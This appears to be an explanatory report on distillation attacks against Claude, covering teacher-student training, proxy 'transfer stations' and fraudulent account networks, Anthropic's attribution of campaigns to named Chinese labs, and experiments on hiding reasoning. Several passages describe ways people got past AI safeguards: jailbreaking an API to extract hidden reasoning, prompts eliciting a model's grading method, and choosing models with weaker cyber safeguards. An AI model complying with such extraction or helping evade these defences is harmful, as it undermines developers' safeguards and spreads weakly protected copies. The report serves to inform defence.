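# Anthropic's defenses against distillation attacks on Claude, and the reported 90% to 99% drop in harvested data

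## What distillation is and what Anthropic announced

On Monday 12 October 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of data that rivals take from Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction at "around 90 to 99 percent", based on what the company calls early evidence. The percentage refers to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes before it answers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three groups of safeguards. The first limits who can reuse that reasoning and how. The second is a classifier, a program that sorts requests or responses into allowed and disallowed,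 which blocks attempts to make Claude reveal the reasoning. The third acts against accounts that keep trying, through bans, tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic uses "distillation attack" to mean a covert, large-scale campaign to reproduce one model's abilities in another without the permission of the first model's developer. Anthropic says its concern is partly about safety, because firms that copy leading models have released the copies with weaker safeguards, and these copies could help people do serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since a cheaply made copy competes with Claude for customers.

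### How distillation works

Anthropic's February post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens in a chosen body of text, which in distillation is text the teacher wrote.

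Most people use Claude through a chat window. A distiller uses the API, which lets a developer's software send requests to a model and receive replies, because a program can send requests day and night without anyone typing. A request usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for the whole conversation, followed by the user's message. The distiller's program sends a great many of these requests and stores every reply.

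Suppose the distiller wants a student that programs well. One request among many might have a system prompt that tells the model to act as a careful Python programmer, and a message that asks for a function returning the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if the list has no such number. The teacher could reply:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
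    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
```

The program saves the request and reply as one training record, with the request as the input and the function as the output to imitate. The distiller can check the reply before keeping it by running the code. The function should return 3 for the list 3, 5, 5 and nothing for the list 4, 4. The distiller discards any reply that fails the check.

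Training then turns the record into a series of small prediction exercises, one for each token of the reply. A few of them, with a simplified division into tokens, look like this:

| Text the student receives | Token it should predict |
|---|---|
| the request | `def` |
| the request, then `def` | `second` |
| the request, then `def second` | `_largest` |
| the request and the first line, then `distinct =` | `sorted` |

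At each position the student assigns some probability to the token that the teacher wrote, and the training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the student gives `sorted` a probability of 0.30, the penalty is 1.20. At 0.90 it would be 0.11. The software adds up the penalties and shifts the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. With x for the request, y₁ to y_T for the teacher's tokens and q for the student's probabilities, the total is

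L(text) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A single record changes the student almost not at all, but over hundreds of thousands of records the student learns to reproduce what they have in common, such as how the teacher divides up a task, which library functions it uses and how it handles a list with too few entries. The distiller doesn't need the teacher's weights to do this.

Distillers can also use a teacher model without training the student to imitate its answers. Anthropic reported that some campaigns against Claude produced tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. In one campaign, Claude supplied the scores by grading answers against a rubric. A student trained on those scores may never see an example answer written by Claude, but its training still depends on Claude's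 ability to tell good work from bad.

### Text and probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave distillation its name in 2015. They had full access to the teacher, and they trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of output probabilities instead of only its final choice. In the example above, after `distinct =`, the teacher might put a probability of 0.80 on `sorted`, 0.15 on `list` and the remaining 0.05 on everything else. A text record preserves only the token `sorted`. The full probabilities also show that `list` was a reasonable alternative and that nearly everything else was not, and they carry such information at every position of every answer. Applied to a language model, with p for the teacher's probabilities and v running over the whole vocabulary, the penalty becomes

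L(full) = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the API draws each token from p without altering it, then over many replies `sorted` appears at that point about 80% of the time and `list` about 15%, so the average of the text-only penalty approaches the full penalty. Training on text therefore pushes the student in the same direction on average, but with more noise. A distiller who can't see the probabilities can partly compensate by collecting more replies, which is one reason the number of exchanges matters so much in this dispute.

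An API normally returns only text to the customer. *Building with extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, shows a sample response with a thinking block for the reasoning, followed by a text block for the answer. Neither block lists probabilities. The thinking block also includes a field called the signature, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends the signature back unchanged as the conversation continues. Some other developers' APIs have offered the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, but a company that fears copying has good reason to withhold them, and most customers don't need them.

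Probabilities are also awkward to transfer between different companies' models. They refer to tokens in the teacher's vocabulary, so a student that splits text into different tokens cannot match them entry by entry. A distiller can train almost any student on plain text because it avoids this problem.

### When distillation is legitimate

Anthropic described distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and noted that leading AI laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company may also distill another developer's model if that developer agrees, either in a contract or through the licence of a model whose weights anyone can download. A permitted project and a forbidden one could use identical prompts, records and training software.

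Anthropic's Usage Policy and Terms of Service prohibit large-scale illicit distillation, according to *Preserved thinking*, the company's help page on the new limits. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a broader statement from the company in June, that using Claude to develop competing models violates the terms. Under that wording, the student model's purpose matters as well as the source of its training data.

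Geography is a separate ground. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. The ban applied even to harmless uses. It leads to the third element, false identity, because the campaigns Anthropic described in February ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

These breaches often occur together, but not always. A hobbyist in Ohio who, under their own name, trains a small rival chatbot on a few thousand Claude answers may break the terms. An office worker in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to polish emails evades the regional ban without distilling anything. A distillation attack has to be covert, large and aimed at copying the model, so neither person is running one.

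"Illicit" is Anthropic's word. In February the company based the accusation on its own terms of service and regional restrictions, but a breach of those rules is not a court finding that the copying was illegal. The deception is easier to judge, because a customer who opens accounts under false names to get around a ban knows the seller has refused the sale.

### The Claude models concerned

Anthropic sells Claude in several classes, which its *Claude models explained* ranks by how hard a problem each can reliably handle. Haiku is the fastest and cheapest, Sonnet is for everyday work, Opus is for business tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and Mythos is the highest class. The Mythos class has two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos is for trusted organizations that work on sensitive cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the general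 public.

According to 许, the classifier covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026. Opus 5 came later as a cheaper model for daily use, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Six days later Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, which *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Customers pay by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input.

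| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, and its limits on the reuse of reasoning apply to both. The strongest models are obviously attractive as teachers for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published on 10 September, covers eight months of cases, from fraud to weapons development. The only case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of distillation.

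At these prices, a 500-token answer from Opus 5.5 costs one cent, so a million such answers cost about $10,000, not counting charges for the prompts and any reasoning. Even a bill many times larger would be small compared with the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. But Anthropic does not sell to laboratories in China, so they have to reach Claude through accounts that appear to belong to someone else.

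## How distillers harvest data through false accounts and proxy networks

Many of those accounts belong to proxy networks, services that route requests to Claude through many accounts, hiding who sent them and from where. Most public knowledge of how Chinese laboratories use these networks comes from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, the company accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude's outputs, and it accused seven in its threat report of 10 September. Other writers have studied the networks independently, since laboratories are only some of their customers.

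### Reaching Claude from China

Chinese developers call a proxy network a transfer station (中转站). *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how one works. The customer changes one setting so that a program sends its requests to the station's server outside China instead of to Anthropic's. The station forwards each request under one of its own Claude accounts and returns the reply. Anthropic sees the station's account and location. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs no foreign bank card.

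The station's operator usually gets the accounts from merchants who register them in bulk. Other businesses supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks and payment cards that work abroad. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian, relying partly on informal conversations, reports that agents now travel to Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass the check in person. Few businesses handle more than one or two of these steps. A ban therefore removes some accounts but leaves their suppliers in place, and a replacement station can open within hours.

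Stations are also cheap. A common price is one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. At a 90% discount, the million Opus 5.5 answers that Anthropic would sell for about $10,000 cost about $1,000. Operators keep prices low by collecting the $5 of free credit on new accounts, reselling other people's unused quota, or splitting one $200 subscription among several customers, since a flat-price plan can provide far more than $200 worth of tokens at API prices. Some pay with stolen cards, so the tokens cost them almost nothing. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers send their customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots.

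Proxy services can also keep prices low by substituting a cheaper model for the one advertised, since customers can't see which model wrote a reply. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 proxy services and tested eight models on each of three of them. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies failed a test that compares them with known patterns in the advertised model's output. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the three services. The tests covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the rate of substitution for Claude is unknown. Substitution would harm a laboratory more than a student polishing an essay, because the laboratory would train its own model on a weaker model's replies while believing they came from Opus.

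### Spreading the requests

Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of the 17 services run on open-source programs, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. These programs hold a pool of account keys, assign each request to one of them and automatically retry requests that fail. Willison points out that both programs have honest uses, such as balancing a business's own traffic over several accounts. Transfer stations use them to run what Anthropic calls hydra clusters, which are networks of fraudulent accounts spread over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

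Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Divided evenly, that is fewer than six requests a day per account. A programmer can easily send more in an afternoon, so no single account would look unusual.

Other campaigns made less effort to avoid detection. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges (a request and its reply) a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. An account that active is clearly automated, but many legitimate business accounts are too.

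Spreading the work across accounts also leaves traces, because the accounts have to act together. In DeepSeek's earlier campaign, Anthropic noticed that different accounts sent identical patterns of requests, with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It interpreted this as load balancing, which distributes work evenly so that no account becomes a bottleneck.

Larger operations keep accounts in reserve. Alibaba's first pool consisted of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Their requests went through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second one. Anthropic found that some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three competing laboratories rent from the same suppliers.

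### The February campaigns

Anthropic gave an approximate example of a distiller's system prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any bank or university might send the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill that would be useful for training a model.

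The three February campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. It targeted Claude's skill in agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and tests software over many steps, and in using tools such as search engines and other programs. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges. It targeted many of the same abilities, along with data analysis, image understanding and operating a computer through its screen.

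DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, but its requests were the most varied. It had Claude grade answers to supply scores for reinforcement learning. It also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, that Chinese censorship would tolerate. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer away from forbidden subjects. A small number of well-chosen examples may be enough for this sort of work, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of it.

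Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Switching models is technically easy because the sender specifies a model in each API request. The speed of the switch suggests that MiniMax was following Anthropic's releases closely and wanted training data from the newest model. A stronger Claude model can therefore start improving a competitor's training data within a day of its release.

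### The September figures

Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven laboratories since February, and gave minimum counts for five of them. The last column below divides each count by the length of its period, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
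| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. DeepSeek's total is much smaller than Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high during the two weeks Anthropic measured. Harvesting probably grew over the year, though some of the increase could come from better detection. Anthropic did not give the dates of the February campaigns, so outsiders cannot compare the rates.

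Anthropic's figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba replaces an earlier one. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, writes that the letter went to US lawmakers and mentioned more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The two counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June. That is over 2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Anthropic has not explained whether Alibaba sped up in the summer or whether Anthropic later identified Alibaba traffic it had missed in June.

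Alibaba mainly wanted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on subjects such as software engineering and long tasks that a model carries out independently. It also used Claude as an engineering assistant to build training environments for its own models and research new model designs. This second use isn't strictly distillation, but it also depended on false accounts.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, wanted to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. Its researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They first tried to harvest solutions from Claude Fable, but eventually gave up because its cyber safeguards got in the way. They then took the solutions from the best model of another American laboratory, which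 Anthropic doesn't name, and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says the employees chose these two models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

### Other people's conversations

If a distiller invents every prompt, the student model trains only on invented problems. Real users bring messier tasks, with half-finished code and vague instructions, and their requests look like normal traffic because they come from ordinary use. In several of the September cases, laboratories obtained such material from their own customers or bought it.

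Anthropic reported that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar but more selectively. Its software searched incoming requests for text identifying coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged the people using them, and sent some of their requests to Opus. With a single payment to a proxy network, the laboratory got both a good answer for its customer and a training record.

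Xiaomi first answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then replayed the saved conversations to Claude to produce new training data. It sent more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts. Most of the replaying began just as an extended free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have launched the trial to collect material. That's possible, but companies also give new products away to attract users, and the timing would be the same if Xiaomi only later saw a use for the conversations.

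These customers had no reason to expect that an American company would receive their data. The diverted requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, China, which a user with probable links to the Chinese military had loaded into what looked like Kimi. Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had reached MiMo through routing services, which offer many companies' models through one connection and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic said it had no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data.

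A laboratory can also buy conversations that other people have had with Claude. Every request and reply that passes through a transfer station is stored on the operator's server, including long sessions in which a programmer and Claude repair a piece of software and confirm that it works. Qian found Chinese developers who believed that selling these logs was the real business and that cheap access was only a way to attract users. In May 2026 Qian still described systematic sales as unverified, although collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin were circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In its September report, Anthropic said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had used transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude.

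According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy network through a shell company. Customers of such a service would pay for the Claude replies that MiniMax then trains on. Anthropic gave no count of exchanges for SenseTime or MiniMax in September. A count would be hard to produce when a laboratory buys transcripts, because the requests came from ordinary users and the laboratory may never have contacted Claude.

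Most customers of transfer stations are not building rival models. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them, and Uren argues that their payments sustain the market, with logs for distillers as a by-product. On this view, Anthropic's February description of laboratories using proxy services to reach Claude leaves out most of the trade. The September report is closer to Qian's account because it describes operators who serve ordinary users and sell the records to laboratories.

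### From harvest to release

Raw transcripts need a lot of work before they can be used for training, and distillers often had Claude do that work too. Zhipu ran a program that sent harvested reasoning back to Claude for cleaning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges through this program over ten days in June, with 273 accounts in rotation. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and said most of them were for cleaning harvested outputs. The number of exchanges can therefore be much higher than the number of training examples they produce. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data and write new tasks with solutions and tests.

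Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct its customers' software projects from their conversations alone. A student model can then attempt the same task in a working copy of the project and learn from whether its code runs. Claude also condensed long conversations, wrote both sides of imaginary ones between a developer and a model, and judged the quality of answers. SenseTime had Claude write the distillation pipeline, start the training runs and monitor them.

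The laboratory then trains its student model and sells or publishes it. Anthropic followed the MiniMax campaign from data generation to the model's launch. It also connected Alibaba's harvest to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. How much the harvested data improved these models is a separate question, since a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it.

### How Anthropic identified the laboratories

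Proxy networks hide their customers, so each of these accusations depends on identifying who those customers were. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses (which identify connections to the internet), the servers involved, and request metadata (the information that accompanies a request apart from its text). In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

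The evidence is stronger for some laboratories than for others. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers there, and the metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. These details strongly link the requests to the two laboratories, because an unrelated customer of the same proxy network would be unlikely to leave them by chance. On their own, they would prove only that the staff used Claude, as many Chinese programmers do. The repetition and narrow focus of the requests suggest that the purpose was distillation.

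For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. Timing is usually weak evidence because AI companies release models so often that a launch will follow almost any burst of requests. It is stronger evidence here because Anthropic noticed the traffic before the model came out, rather than searching afterward for a launch that fit.

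In September Anthropic again claimed high confidence but explained less about how it reached its conclusions. Some details suggest that it could observe the laboratories very closely, since it knows how DeepSeek's software picked the customers to divert and why Zhipu's employees stopped using Fable. A laboratory that writes its pipeline with Claude's help, as SenseTime did, leaves its code and perhaps its plans in Anthropic's records. If those records are the source, they are better evidence than an IP address, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

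The claim about MiniMax's shell company is the weakest of these claims. Anthropic did not name the company, said it had no obvious links to MiniMax, and noted that it sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But people in China can use Chinese models directly, so a service built to get around American restrictions has little reason to sell access to Chinese models. Anthropic may have better evidence that it is keeping secret.

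The request counts deserve more caution than the identification of the laboratories. Laboratories share proxy networks with each other and with thousands of unrelated users, so attributing requests to a particular laboratory requires judgment. Some requests from a laboratory's staff may be everyday programming rather than distillation. Outsiders cannot repeat the count, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It also argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

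The US government has backed the main accusation. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that names six companies. Five also appear in Anthropic's report, which does not accuse the sixth, StepFun, but does include Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory does not name. The agencies describe transfer stations as Anthropic does and add that some operations switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the two documents are not fully independent. The advisory describes the campaigns as taking place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly distinguishes this from a claim that Beijing directed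 them.

Other companies have seen similar behavior. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and Google has documented attempts against Gemini. These reports make Anthropic's general account more believable, but they can't confirm any of the numbers for Claude.

Proof that a laboratory harvested data does not prove that a particular model was trained on it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and US officials accused it of distilling American models to build K3. A week later, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report strengthened the case that Moonshot was collecting Claude's outputs on a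 large scale in those months. It said Moonshot used the outputs to train its models, but it did not show what they contributed to K3.

### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The companies have said very little. The Next Web reported that none of the six in the US advisory responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the time it covered the June letter. No reply from Xiaomi or SenseTime to the September accusations has been found. Their silence is not an admission, since companies facing possible American sanctions have legal reasons to keep quiet, but nobody has publicly contested details such as the staff profiles or the diverted customers.

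Others have answered in more general terms. In June, the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Tian called distillation a widely used way of compressing models and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

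China's commerce ministry has responded twice. Its July statement on Moonshot flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to a translation by the Georgetown research center CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The second argument defends a practice that the first denies. On 9 September the ministry called the accusations in the new US announcements groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. But many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic refuses to sell Claude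 in China. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not mention the false accounts.

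## Why distillers want Claude's reasoning more than its answers

Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had also turned to extracting and reconstructing that reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. In October, according to 许, Anthropic said that distillers care more about Claude's reasoning than its final output.

The software developer Armin Ronacher explains that a model's reasoning is ordinary text. You can read it in models with public weights, though it can be long and confusing. A student model can learn from it token by token, just as it learns from answers.

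### One problem, three training records

Suppose a distiller asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, but not by both. The answer is 51. Depending on how much of the teacher's output the distiller can see, the training record could take any of these forms:

| Record | Text the student learns to write after the question |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 51 |
| Summarized reasoning | I counted the multiples of each number, removed those in both groups, and checked the method on a shorter range. The answer is 51. |
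| Full reasoning | There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. Multiples of both are multiples of 6, so 16 of them. 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Wait, 67 still counts the multiples of 6 once, and the question excludes them. 67 − 16 = 51. Try 1 to 12: 6 + 4 − 2 − 2 = 6. Listing them gives 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, which is six. The answer is 51. |

Training on the bare answer only makes the student more likely to write 51 after this question. The student can do that by memorizing the number, which won't help when the next question covers 1 to 1,000. It might learn the method from many question-answer pairs, but it would then have to do the whole calculation before writing its first token. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it often can't finish a long calculation that way.

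Full reasoning divides the jump from question to answer into small steps. With x for the question, r₁ to r_T for the tokens of the reasoning, a for the answer and q for the student's probabilities, the two penalties are

L(answer only) = − log q(a | x)

L(with reasoning) = − Σₜ log q(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log q(a | x, r)

The last term is easy to reduce, since almost any student will write 51 after "67 − 16 =". Most of the learning comes from the sum before it, where the student learns to count multiples of 6, reread the question, and test a method on a short range. All of these work on other problems. For 1 to 1,000, the same steps give 500 + 333 − 166 − 166 = 501.

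The summary names the steps but omits the intermediate numbers and the mistake. A student model trained to imitate it learns to write similar summaries, so it has to produce 51 without first writing down 50, 33 or 16.

Reasoning is also useful to a distiller who has Claude grade a student model's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes attackers who ask a model to explain its whole method of evaluation. They learn which criteria the model uses, how it spots errors and how it weighs different factors, whereas a grade alone would give them a single number.

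However, Claude's answers rarely contain only a result like "51". A reply to a programming request contains the program, and the record of a long software task includes the files Claude opened and the commands it ran. The hidden reasoning should add less when a distiller can already see more of the work.

### Experiments with and without reasoning

Experiments on small open models fit that expectation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared student models trained on full reasoning with those trained on final answers alone. The comparison used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a harder set taken from competitions.

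| Student | GSM8K, full reasoning | GSM8K, answer only | MATH, full reasoning | MATH, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

These gaps probably overstate how much new skill the reasoning taught. A student trained only on answers learns to give only answers, so it may stop writing out steps it could already do. A distiller who trained on answers alone would still end up with a poor model. The smallest student gained little on MATH from training on reasoning, perhaps because the problems were too hard for it either way.

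The difference was much smaller when the teacher's visible actions already contained a lot of information. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained students to carry out tasks on websites and tested them on the WebArena benchmark. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks when trained on the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% when trained on the actions alone.

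Cutting the reasoning short lowered students' scores more than removing it. The teacher's passages of reasoning averaged 1,011 characters. Students trained on passages cut off at 500 characters scored 31.0%, and those trained on 250 characters scored 26.8%. The researchers attribute this to the students learning to break off mid-thought. In another test, they gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, and the student's score fell to 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking out of view and left a more summarized version in the text. If so, training on summarized reasoning can be worse than training on none, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

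Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes a similar hazard. Researchers have often seen a student model get unexpectedly worse after training on a teacher's outputs, so a lab that has obtained Claude's text still has to work out how to use it.

### How companies came to hide the reasoning

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning. ChatGPT users saw a summary, and API customers saw none of the reasoning. The company cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and showed the model's reasoning in full. OpenAI then accused DeepSeek of stealing OpenAI's hidden reasoning by jailbreaking the API, which means using prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

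Google first let developers read Gemini's full reasoning, then switched to summaries in May 2025. Fear of distillation was the likely reason, according to Interconnects, which points out that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's visible text.

Anthropic also showed Claude's full reasoning at first. It never used a summarizer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Summaries became the default with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's risk report from that month. The change hid little at first. The summarizer was used in only a small minority of cases, according to Anthropic's documentation for Sonnet 4.5, as cited in the forum comment.

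The restriction is now much tighter. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna looked for reasoning in the session logs of Anthropic's programming tool and found only the encrypted copy, a 600-character signature. Anthropic's API can return a summary, but customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text, which makes Claude's work harder for others to audit. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that by September 2026, showing summaries instead of full reasoning was the standard defense for GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They add that summaries can also keep a model from revealing passwords it has memorized.

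### Anthropic's experiment

To test how much protection summaries give, Anthropic distilled its own model. It started with a pretrained Claude model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. It trained one copy on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarized reasoning.

Anthropic then tested the student models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a written description of a bug or missing feature, and must edit the code. Automated tests check that the edit solves the problem without breaking anything else. 许 reports that the student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

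Those scores correspond to 402 and 359 of 500 problems solved, a difference of 43. Chance in the selection of problems is unlikely to explain this gap. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference is 8.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.7, so it is more than three times the standard error. This calculation doesn't account for how much both scores could change if the training were repeated.

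Training on summaries made the student worse. It failed on 141 problems instead of 98, an increase of 44%. But it still solved 89% as many problems as the other student, so a lab looking for a good programming model would still want it.

The choice between these readings depends mostly on how well the same student would have done without any of Claude's transcripts, a score missing from the reported results. Call it b. Training on full reasoning raised the student's score by 80.4 − b points, and summaries took away 8.6 of them, so the share of the benefit that summaries removed is

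8.6 / (80.4 − b)

If b were 20%, summaries would have removed only 14% of what the student gained, compared with 83% if b were 70%. A pretrained model with no practice at following instructions or using tools would probably start low, which favors the lower figure. A rival laboratory's student might already program well before training on any of Claude's text, and the same 8.6 points would then be a larger share of its gain.

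There is also no run in which a student was trained on answers alone. If such a student also scored about 72%, the summaries would not be helping distillers, and Anthropic would gain nothing by withholding them. If it scored 50%, the summaries would contain a large part of what Anthropic wants to protect.

The comparison has other limitations. Full reasoning is longer than a summary, so unless Anthropic adjusted for length, the student trained on full reasoning had more text to learn from. Both students came from the same model family as their teacher, while a student built by Alibaba or Moonshot starts from different pretraining. SWE-bench Verified also covers only one kind of work.

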